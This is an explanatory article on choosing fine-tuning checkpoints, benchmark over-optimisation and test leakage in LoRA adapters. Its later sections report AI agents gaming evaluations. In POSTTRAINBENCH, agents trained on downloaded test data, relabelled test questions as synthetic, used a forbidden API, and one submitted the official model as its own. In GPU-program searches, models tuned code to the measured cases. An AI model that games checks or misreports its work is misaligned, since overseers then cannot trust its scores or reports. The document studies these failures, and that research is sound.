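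Results also varied between configurations in ways the averages don't show. With the full mathematics validation set, the accuracy rule beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 configurations and did worse in 10, though some of this variation is noise. In one subgroup, a slightly larger collection of GSM8K runs, agreement beat the last checkpoint by 0.25 points, with an interval above zero (0.03 to 0.47). But that is one of six such subgroup results, and on the larger GSM8K set the gain from agreement was only 0.03.

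A single developer can't realistically detect effects this small. In the running example, two checkpoints get different results on about 42 of 500 problems, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.3 points. The developer would need about 37,000 problems for a difference of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error. Chang and colleagues could measure smaller effects only by averaging over many runs.

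The last checkpoint may do well because of the training schedule. In these runs the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, rises briefly at the start and then falls steadily. Late steps change the weights only slightly, so the last few checkpoints should be similar, and the last has had the most training. The last checkpoint could be a worse choice if training goes on too long or the learning rate stays high until the end.

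These experiments all used small training sets and models of at most 14 billion parameters. They also provide less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of comparisons, because the mathematics analyses use overlapping sets of runs, and Chang and colleagues designed those analyses after the runs were complete. The larger GSM8K experiment reuses existing runs and their test answers. Only the 12 commonsense runs are new, and they cover four configurations, each a 4- or 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA.

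### Measuring same-item optimism

Chang and colleagues also measured what happens when a developer chooses a checkpoint and reports its gain on the same items. They randomly split the test items in half, found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They then swapped the halves and did the same again, using 200 random splits for each of the 75 runs.

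The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points (0.92 to 1.80) on the half used for selection, but by only 0.05 points (−0.22 to 0.34) on the other half. The difference of 1.29 points (1.01 to 1.59, calculated before rounding) is the same-item optimism, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. Both halves are the same size, so a difference in test precision can't explain the gap.

The effect is consistent in size with the previous section's calculation, in which the best of 20 equally good checkpoints appeared to lead by 1.7 points on 500 problems. A lead due entirely to sampling noise should also shrink by a factor of √2 when the number of items doubles, from 1.33 points to 0.94. When Chang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint on the whole test set, its lead over the last checkpoint was close to this, at 0.97 points.

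Choosing by agreement reduced the optimism to 0.31 points but did not eliminate it, because the checkpoints' answers to the test questions still determined which one was chosen. Withholding the correct answers is therefore not enough to make a test set independent.

The split-half test can't detect a benchmark-specific gain, which would appear on both halves.

### Choosing during reinforcement fine-tuning

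The training data discussed so far are worked solutions that the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model instead writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The average training reward is available at every step without extra evaluation, but it can be a misleading way to choose a checkpoint because training directly optimizes it.

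Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a more careful procedure in *PRAGREST*. They train models to understand implied meaning, such as recognising that "This town is a chimney" means the town is dirty. Each model writes its own practice questions, and its untrained version judges whether each answer matches a reference answer. Park and colleagues save a checkpoint at every step and choose between them using newly generated questions, 100 for each of six kinds of implied meaning, after removing any that appear in the training data. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, and ties go to the later one. They don't use the four public benchmarks that provide the final results to choose the checkpoint.

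This prevents a checkpoint from being chosen because it has memorised the practice questions, and it keeps the final results from being inflated by reusing the same questions. But the score on the fresh questions comes from the same judge that supplied the training reward. Park and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human reviewers on 80 of 100 answers. Of the answers the judge accepted, 22% had not been marked correct by the reviewers. If training has taught the model a kind of wrong answer that the judge tends to accept, the checkpoint that gives this answer most often will also gain on the fresh questions, and generating more of them would only make that checkpoint more certain to be chosen.

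The 14-billion-parameter model gained an average of 5.5 points across the three accuracy benchmarks, so the judge was good enough for training to work. Those results can't show whether human graders or an unrelated judge would have chosen a better checkpoint from the same run.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the training logs to choose a checkpoint. They take the problems from the 100 steps before each checkpoint and average the reward over only those where the model gave its own answers the lowest probability. They reason that rewards on hard problems reflect ability better than rewards on problems that nearly every checkpoint solves. They trained three small models on three mathematics datasets, saved 10 checkpoints per run, and compared five selection rules on four benchmarks.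 By their count, their rule was best or tied for best in 20 of 36 comparisons, and choosing the last checkpoint was in 7. Choosing by reward on a validation set was never best when they trained on competition problems.

This result is promising for a rule that takes almost no extra work, but it should be read with caution. Nguyen and colleagues chose what share of problems the rule counts as hard by accuracy on MATH-500, one of their four test benchmarks. MATH-500 was therefore partly a selection set for their rule, though not for most of the rules they compared it with. The models have at most a billion parameters, and two of them score so low on some benchmarks that a few answers determine which rule wins. On a set of 272 undergraduate problems, they solved about 2 to 13. Each comparison also uses only three seeds.

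A checkpoint may also be a starting point for more training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained models on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The models with the highest accuracy after the first stage were often not the best after the second. For instance, repeating the same examples for up to eight passes led to higher accuracy after the first stage than stopping at two, but a worse final model.

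Validation loss did better than accuracy at predicting the final result here. For models trained on varying amounts of the same data, the rank correlation with final performance was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.94 for loss with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.78 and 0.90 with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Another good predictor was Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.92. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for any k up to n is

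Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Kang and colleagues used 256 answers per problem, which makes this an expensive rule.

Reinforcement learning of this type can only improve on a problem if the model sometimes solves it, so a good starting checkpoint needs a variety of approaches as well as a high average score. Training for too many passes over the same solutions may narrow that variety, and the loss on new solutions then rises even as accuracy continues to improve. Loss is therefore a poor guide for a developer who will deploy the adapter without further training, but a developer who plans to train it further has a reason to check it.

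Kang and colleagues warn against using loss to compare models trained on different datasets, because a validation set resembles some datasets more than others. Pass@64 did not have this problem, and its correlations with final performance were 0.94 and 0.98 in those comparisons. One weakness is that they measured final performance by the best result from several reinforcement learning runs and checkpoints.

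### Differences between seeds

Chang and colleagues chose among checkpoints from one run at a time. The developer in the running example has four runs, so keeping the last checkpoint from each still leaves four candidates. These may differ a lot even if the developer used the same settings for every run.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three LoRA adapters trained to make a 35-billion-parameter model reason in Greek, using the same settings but different seeds. The differences between the three were larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe tested in the study, though all three always reasoned in Greek and at similar length. The base model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and the paper leaves open whether this makes differences between seeds larger.

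If one seed produces a better adapter, the advantage is real and the developer can keep that adapter, but it would be a mistake to credit the training settings for it. A developer who tries four learning rates with one run each, and finds one run a point ahead, has learned little about learning rates and should not expect to repeat the result by training again. In Park and colleagues' experiments, for example, the main 14-billion-parameter run scored 86.5% on a benchmark of indirect yes-or-no answers, compared with 82.7% for the original model. The average over three independent runs was 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which reduces the gain from 3.8 points to 2.4.

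Scores also vary because of randomness in the evaluation, which does not reflect real differences between adapters. Language models often choose each token at random according to its probability, so one model can get different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 repeated evaluations of nine models on three mathematics benchmarks, in which the standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 points. The variation was greatest on small benchmarks, one of which has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by about 3 points.

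Averaging several evaluations reduces the noise that comes from choosing tokens at random. Chang and colleagues avoided this noise by always taking the most probable next token. But if the deployed model will choose tokens at random, the developer should test it that way and repeat the test.

For the running example, this suggests comparing only the last checkpoint of each run on the 300 held-back problems, which takes 1,200 generated solutions instead of 6,000. It also reduces the lead a checkpoint can gain by luck. If all the checkpoints were equally good, and the errors had the same correlation as before, the best of 20 would appear to lead the average by 2.2 points on 300 problems, and the best of four by 1.2. The developer gives up any advantage an earlier checkpoint might have, but with a validation set of about this size, Chang and colleagues' accuracy rule recovered almost none of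 that advantage on average.

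## What stronger search against a benchmark does to an adapter

A developer who compares the final checkpoints of four runs uses the benchmark very lightly. Many developers go further by trying dozens of settings, searching over the adapter's weights directly, or handing the whole job to an AI agent. As the search gets stronger, the score has more influence on the resulting adapter.

### Ordering the methods by selection pressure

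| Method | What the score decides | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a saved checkpoint | Which finished adapter to keep | The weights of every candidate |
| Sweeping settings and seeds | Which run to keep, and often which settings to try next | How each run updates its weights |
| Gradient-free search | Which weights or mixtures to try next | The base model and the scoring rule |
| Reinforcement learning on a benchmark-like reward | The direction of each weight update | The training problems and the scoring rule |
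| An agent that runs the whole loop | Data, code, settings, answer format and stopping time | Only what the rules protect |

The boundary between choosing from a pool of checkpoints and searching is loose. A sweep that the developer plans in full and scores once at the end is just a larger pool of checkpoints, but it becomes a slow search if the developer looks at ten scores before choosing the next ten settings.

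Reinforcement learning is also hard to rank by strength of search. It uses a very large number of scores, but they are usually for answers to training problems rather than to the benchmark's own items. It can therefore produce a large benchmark-specific gain, by teaching the model whatever the scoring script accepts, without adding same-item optimism. A gradient-free search that scores each candidate on the 500 benchmark problems can produce both the gain and the optimism.

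### Searching over adapters without gradients

Ordinary training uses a gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss. Benchmark accuracy has no useful gradient, because a tiny change usually leaves every final answer the same. Gradient-free methods instead build candidate adapters, score them, and use the scores to decide what to build next.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, search over mixtures of existing adapters. They trained nearly 200 LoRA adapters for the language model FLAN-T5, each on a different task. For a new task, they draw 20 of these adapters and give each one a mixing weight, w. The mixture adds this to a layer's output:

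(w₁B₁ + … + w₂₀B₂₀)(w₁A₁ + … + w₂₀A₂₀)x

The same 20 mixing weights apply in every layer, so the search has only 20 numbers to find. It starts with all of them at zero, which gives the base model. An optimisation program then chooses a set of weights, builds the mixture and measures its loss on a handful of examples of the new task. A small penalty for large weights is added to the loss. The program uses the results to choose the next set, and repeats this for at most 40 rounds.

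A developer could replace that loss with accuracy on the 500 benchmark problems without changing anything else. Every mixture after the first would then depend on how earlier mixtures had scored on those problems. If 40 mixtures were equally good, with the error correlation assumed for the running example, the highest-scoring one would appear to be 2.0 points better than the average. The actual lead could be larger, because each round builds on earlier lucky scores, or smaller, because similar mixtures answer most problems identically.

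Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) move the adapters themselves in *Model Swarms*. In each round an adapter keeps some of its previous direction, moves towards the best position it has held and the best that any adapter has held, and moves away from the worst. The score on a small validation set determines which positions count as best and worst.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that gradient-free search can adjust billions of weights at once. They changed all of a model's weights, but a developer could apply the same steps to the A and B matrices of a LoRA adapter:

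1. Make 30 copies of the current adapter and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the benchmark.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives each copy a multiplier.
4. Update the adapter: new weights = old weights + step size × average of (multiplier × noise).
5. Start again from the new weights.

The benchmark score from step 2 determines the update at step 4. Suppose the 30 copies average 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. A copy that scores 71.2% gets a multiplier of +1, so the adapter moves towards that copy's noise, and a copy that scores 68.8% gets −1, so the adapter moves away from that copy's noise. The multiplier is the same whether the extra correct answers came from better mathematics or better formatting.

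Gradient-free search may still be less prone to exploiting a reward than reinforcement learning, though the evidence comes from one narrow task. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, reinforcement learning without a penalty for moving away from the original model sometimes produced useless short outputs, while their gradient-free method did not. They suggest that a group of noisy copies is harder to push into an exploit than a single model.

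### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens to the goal as optimisation continues. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against a proxy, and recorded the gold score throughout.

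They express the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of a model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For picking the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The change in gold reward, R, followed these curves:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β controls how strongly the curve bends. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best of n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd. Past the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

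The same distance formula applies to picking one adapter from a pool. Choosing from 20 gives d = 1.43, and doubling that takes nearly 10,000 candidates. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates. The best of 20 achieves 92% of the peak gain, and the best of 10,000 still achieves 81%. The gain would return to zero only at about 24 million candidates. On a curve like this, ordinary checkpoint selection is safe, and the peak is broad enough that a developer doesn't need to find it exactly. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than selection from any practical pool could.

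For 4 to 10,000 candidates, the expected maximum κ is about 1.3 times d. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the real gain is therefore nearly linear in d, and β is near zero. The real gain turns downward only if the errors are heavy-tailed or dependent.

Gao and colleagues found that optimising against larger proxy models produced higher gold rewards. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning to keep the model close to the original. At a given distance from the original, this penalty produced no more gold reward than stopping an unpenalised run early.

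Their gold model is itself a reward model, and a script that checks final answers makes different mistakes from a learned proxy, so their constants don't carry over to mathematics adapters. But Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in quality in methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Quality sometimes started to fall during the first pass through the data. Gui and colleagues found few reversals among 32 answers, as one would expect if such small pools usually lie before the peak.

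Reinforcement learning may also change how a model behaves in later evaluations. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tasks with tools. R1-Zero, which was trained mainly by reinforcement learning, exploited weaknesses in the evaluation substantially more often. Because the comparison covers only one pair of models, other differences in their training could explain the result.

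### An early-stopping rule

A developer who can see only the proxy doesn't know where the true reward peaks. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward can start to fall. They studied small environments with finitely many states and actions, and described an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a linear function of those frequencies, so each reward has a single direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is θ.

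At first, training moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward rises as long as θ is less than 90°. But the frequencies can't be negative and must be possible in the environment, so sooner or later training reaches a boundary. It then has to travel along the boundary, at some angle φ to the proxy's direction. Its angle to the true reward could now be as large as φ + θ, so the true reward is certain to rise only if that sum is below 90°, which is the same as

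cos φ > sin θ

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, divided by the most that one unit could gain, so the developer can measure it. The rule is to stop when this ratio falls to sin θ.

The rule needs θ, or at least an upper limit on it, in advance. As a rough analogy, a correlation is the cosine of an angle. In the running example, the correlation of 0.49 between benchmark score and intended behaviour would correspond to an angle of 61°, whose sine is 0.87. Training would have to stop once its progress fell below 87% of the maximum rate, which could be almost immediately. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold would be 44%. The guarantee doesn't apply to an adapter, because its accuracy is not a linear function of its weights, but these numbers show how early a cautious rule stops training when the measure is weak.

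The rule protects against the worst true reward within the angle θ, but it stops too soon for most other true rewards within that angle. θ is also hard to estimate. The developer in the running example could ask a teacher to grade the working of several adapters and compare the grades with their benchmark scores, but those grades would also let the developer choose between the adapters directly, without estimating θ. The estimate might also fail later in training because of extremal Goodhart.

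### Agents that run the whole loop

*POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can train a base model, which has learned only to continue text, to do well on a given benchmark. Each agent is a language model that can write and run code, search the web and react to the results. It gets one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one of seven benchmarks, a single GPU and ten hours. It receives no training data or starter code, and chooses its own method.

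The agent may not train on the benchmark's test data, alter the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model reads the agent's code and data to check for violations, and a run that breaks the rules receives the base model's score. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to benchmarks where the model developers' own instruction-tuned versions improve least on the base models.

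The table gives average scores across the four base models. "With examples" means the prompt contains a few solved examples and leaves out the usual chat formatting.

| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
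| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any agent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.6, GPT-5.2 at 21.4 and GPT-5.4 at 20.2. The standard deviations between runs were 1.1 to 2.4 points, so the order of the top few is uncertain. These standings are from March 2026, and several stronger models have been released since. Epoch AI charts newer results from the public leaderboard.

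The best agent, Opus 4.6, tripled the base models' average score. Rank and colleagues point out that much of this improvement comes from teaching the models to follow instructions and put answers in the expected format, because base models often fail a test whose answers they know. It is more informative to compare the trained models with base models given a few examples in the prompt (the second column). The trained models scored 5.1 points higher overall, but function calling, where a model must write a command in an exact format, contributes 5.5 points to that difference. On the other six benchmarks together, the trained models did slightly worse. On school mathematics, even after ten hours of the agent's work, they scored lower than the base models with examples.

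On function calling, agents also beat the official models. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for the official version, and another trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84%. Rank and colleagues note that the official developers were aiming for a general assistant, while the agents optimised for one test. They also highlight an agent's score of 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for the official Gemma model. With 448 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so that lead could easily be luck, especially since it was picked from many runs.

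Rank and colleagues describe the test set as held out, but agents can measure their progress on it. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), each agent receives an evaluation file that scores the model on the benchmark's test set. The rules forbid training on the test items but allow an agent to use the scores to decide what to do next.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's programming and found that the model scored zero on 20 HumanEval problems. The agent wrote a LoRA training script that filtered out examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time, so it cut the number to 20,000. The resulting adapter scored 28.7% on 150 problems. With under an hour left, the agent trained again for two passes over 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The filter was a sensible precaution against leakage, but the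 agent still used test scores to guide its work.

### How the agents broke the rules

In an audit of newly evaluated agents, the language model judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. The most common violation was downloading the benchmark and training on it. Other agents copied test questions into data they labeled as synthetic, and in one case Opus 4.6 changed the function names but kept the logic and test cases. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model as its own work.

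These agents had instructions not to use test data, and most acknowledged the rule. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted early in its run that it was not allowed to use the OpenAI interface to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues suggest that the instruction was no longer in the text the agent could see. The same agent repeatedly trained on function-calling test data that the publisher had labelled "train", which looks more like a mistake than deception.

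Some violations resemble ordinary development. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling items its model had failed and generated training examples to fix those failures, which the judge counted as contamination. Human developers do something similar when they read the problems an adapter got wrong and collect more examples of the same kind, and many would call it error analysis. In either case, the benchmark score is no longer independent evidence.

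Rank and colleagues argue that stronger agents may be better at finding ways to cheat. Their evidence is that Opus 4.6, which scored highest, also had the most flags, 12 across 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second, had none. There are too few agents to establish a correlation, and the judge may have missed some violations or flagged innocent runs. The result does show that a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee that an agent followed the rules.

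### Wins that did not carry over

Benchmark fitting doesn't require forbidden data. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied search loops in which nobody asked the model to game the test and the final check stayed outside the loop. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote graphics processor (GPU) programs for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, the model received the best program so far and its speed and correctness on each measured configuration, such as a problem size. It then wrote a new version, which replaced the old one if the score improved.

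After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning program on a configuration held out of the search. Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations, 16 (30%) did not keep the improvement on the held-out configuration.

Nine of the 16 failures were programs tuned to the measured configurations at the expense of others. In one task, every measured case had a parameter d equal to 2, and Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured cases but only 0.90 times as fast when d was 3. Two more programs gave wrong results on configurations that the search had never run. Three used a strategy that suited the measured conditions. One of these was designed for evenly spread data, and its speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02 when the data were skewed. Two others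 were harmless because the hardware was already at its limit on the new configuration, so no program could have run much faster.

Without the two harmless cases, the failure rate is 26%. But the headline figure also misses four winning programs that contained code written specially for the held-out configuration, which several task descriptions had accidentally revealed. These programs passed the final test, so Gallego counts them as successes. Adding them to the 14 real failures raises the failure rate to 34%. In new runs without the disclosure, all four kinds of special code disappeared, and in one of those tasks the winner's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original's.

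Gallego studied GPU programs, which, unlike adapters, can read the problem size and explicitly branch on it. An adapter could still respond to wording or layout that all 500 benchmark problems share and pupils' questions lack. The closest parallel to this is a program by Opus 4.7 that had no special branch. It was 2.10 times as fast in the measured mode but only 0.34 times as fast in another, because a change that helped the first overloaded the processor's fast memory in the second. The model's written reasoning never mentioned the second mode. An adapter could lose an unmeasured ability in the same way, with nothing in its weights that a developer would recognise as a shortcut.

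These searches tried fewer candidates than the 20 checkpoints in the running example, so counting candidates underestimates the selection pressure when each one is a response to detailed feedback. Gallego also proves a bound on score inflation that depends on the amount of feedback. The 30% rate is weak evidence about adapters because it comes from one type of chip, with one search for each pairing of task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one original win did not recur, and another task produced almost the same slowdown through different code.

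### Does low rank limit benchmark fitting?

A LoRA adapter has far fewer trainable weights than the full model, so it might have little room to memorise a benchmark. Wang and Li (2025) found some support for this in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, either fully or with rank-16 LoRA, on scientific papers published after GPT-2 was trained. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model and used a plagiarism detector to compare them with the training data.

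Fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models copied more as they grew and as more of the training texts were duplicates. When each text appeared 20 times, the smallest model's rate of paraphrased plagiarism passed 50%. With LoRA, plagiarism stayed near zero at every model size and level of duplication. Wang and Li also trained LoRA adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical conversations, and fewer than five of the generated texts closely resembled a training example. They did not fully fine-tune Llama, so only the GPT-2 results compare the two methods directly.

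Some of the difference may be because LoRA learned less. Wang and Li describe a single learning rate for their GPT-2 comparison, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. On the medical conversations, GPT-2's score for overlap with reference answers barely changed under either method, going from 0.081 before training to 0.084 after full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and 0.082 after LoRA. The adapter's settings also affected how similar outputs were to the training text. Raising the constant that scales BAx, without raising the rank, produced a few outputs very close to that text, while randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training (dropout) reduced the similarity.

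Their test was also harder than fitting a benchmark. They gave each model only a marker for the start of a text and checked whether it reproduced passages from training. On a benchmark, the adapter is given the question and only has to produce a short answer. If each of 500 answers is a whole number below 1,000, the answer key holds about 5,000 bits of information. A rank-16 adapter for one GPT-3 matrix has 393,216 weights, and even if each stored only a tenth of a bit, together they could store nearly eight times that much.

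Low rank is unlikely to stop an adapter from memorising answers that are in its training data. It offers even less protection against benchmark-specific gains such as better formatting, which require only a simple change in behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for a new task, and this applies to unwanted changes as well.

A tighter limit is the number of the adapter's properties that the benchmark score can influence. LoraHub's search adjusts 20 mixing weights, whereas the 30-copy search can adjust every entry of A and B. Cawley and Talbot saw more overfitting when their selection criterion had more settings to adjust, so by the same reasoning LoraHub's smaller search should overfit less. A high-rank adapter picked from four finished runs has less opportunity to fit the benchmark than a rank-one adapter that an agent retrains after reading every item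 the adapter got wrong.

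## Baselines that show how much of a gain comes from leaked test material

An adapter's gain over its base model may come from a mix of better mathematics, better formatting and leakage, which is any route by which information about test items reaches training or selection. A developer can estimate the effect of leakage by training a second model without the leaked material and giving both models the same test. A leakage-aware baseline is a comparison model built to show how much of a score could come from leakage. There are several kinds, which separate different sources of the gain.

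In the running example, the base model scores 62% on the 500 benchmark problems and the chosen adapter scores 70%. The developer then finds reworded benchmark problems in the training data, removes them and repeats the recipe. The new adapter scores 66%.

### How leakage changes which checkpoint wins

Test material leaks most obviously when the training data contain exact copies of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for benchmark items. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The team has since fixed the error.

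A few leaked problems can change which checkpoint scores highest. Suppose 20 of the 500 benchmark problems are in the training data of one of the developer's four runs. That run's checkpoints would normally solve about 14 of them, so memorising the other six adds 1.2 points. This is more than the 1-point standard deviation assumed earlier for real differences between checkpoints. Later checkpoints have trained on the leaked problems more often, so the score is biased towards longer training.

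A semantic duplicate, a training item that teaches what is needed to solve a test item but is worded differently, has the same effect. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues found a training example that asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second.

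The base model may also have been trained on the test before the developer downloads it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that are not in their input. All 20 checkpoints in the running example share one base model, so this would not affect their ranking if they could all reproduce the test equally well. But some training settings may make a checkpoint reproduce more of the test than other settings do.

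Selecting checkpoints by their scores on test items is also a form of leakage, even if the training data contains no test items, because it favours checkpoints that were lucky on those items. An AI agent that reads the failed items and writes similar training examples combines this form of leakage with semantic duplicates.

### What each baseline can separate

| Comparison model | What the comparison estimates | What it leaves open |
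|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | The total effect of training and selection | How much of it is leakage |
| Same recipe with duplicates removed | The effect of the duplicates the developer found | Duplicates the developer missed, and earlier exposure of the base model |
| Training on similar items that are not duplicates | Whether a shared topic or style is enough to raise the score | Whether the items were similar enough |
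| Deliberate training on test items | How high leakage alone could push the score | How much leakage occurred |
| Reinforcement learning with random rewards | How much of the gain needs no information about right answers | Where that gain comes from |
| Equal benchmark training for every model | Which model is best after the same preparation | Memory of particular test items |

The usual baseline is the untouched base model, which is the least useful one for measuring leakage. Adding a few solved examples to its prompt, as Rank and colleagues did, removes some of the adapter's advantage from formatting but does not correct for leaked test items.

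### Why filters miss most duplicates

Many developers delete training text that shares a long run of words, often 13, with a test item. To see what such filters miss, Spiesberger and colleagues converted 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. A language model then judged whether the training items closest to each test item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, were semantic duplicates. It found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

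A count of problems with at least one duplicate is sensitive to false positives. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated pairs, about the rate the team found when it checked MBPP pairs by hand, would flag at least one of 100 pairs for 99% of problems. However, a second, stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, and about 40% of the closest MBPP matches were duplicates, which is more than false positives could explain. The judge also missed some real duplicates.

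Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published filters to the confirmed pairs. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problem statements were different but the same algorithm solved both, so the filters had little shared text to match.

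The team trained a better filter by fine-tuning a language model with LoRA on the judge's labels, and it recognised 89% of the MBPP duplicates in a validation set. A developer who trains "without duplicates" but has no such tool has mostly removed exact copies.

### Training LoRA adapters on duplicates

In its main experiments, the team trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. The team split each benchmark in half, trained on copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested the adapter on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that the adapters learned to imitate. For each benchmark, the team also tested the adapters on a control benchmark meant to require similar abilities.

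The team used three benchmarks. MuSR items are murder mysteries generated from a logic tree, and the model has to choose between two suspects. The semantic duplicates tell a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changes that do not affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, the team reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote alternative Python solutions.

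The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash in the "Seen half" column means that there is only one score for the benchmark.

| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| MuSR, similar items (two sets) | – | 65.3 and 68.6 | 26.7 and 25.1 |
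| ZebraLogic, no training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
| ZebraLogic, similar items | – | 22.9 | not given |
| MBPP, no training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP, similar items | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

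The gap between the two halves measures how much the adapter memorized particular items. It was 14 points after training on exact copies of MBPP. On MuSR it was close to zero, even with exact copies, so the adapter had apparently learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

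A split-half test like Chang and colleagues' would not detect such a gain. On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, although the adapter had trained on duplicates of only one half.

It is debatable whether the gain on unseen items should count as leakage. Many benchmarks come with a training set, and learning from it is legitimate. But if the score is meant to show general reasoning, then whatever its source, a gain limited to one style of murder mystery is specific to the benchmark.

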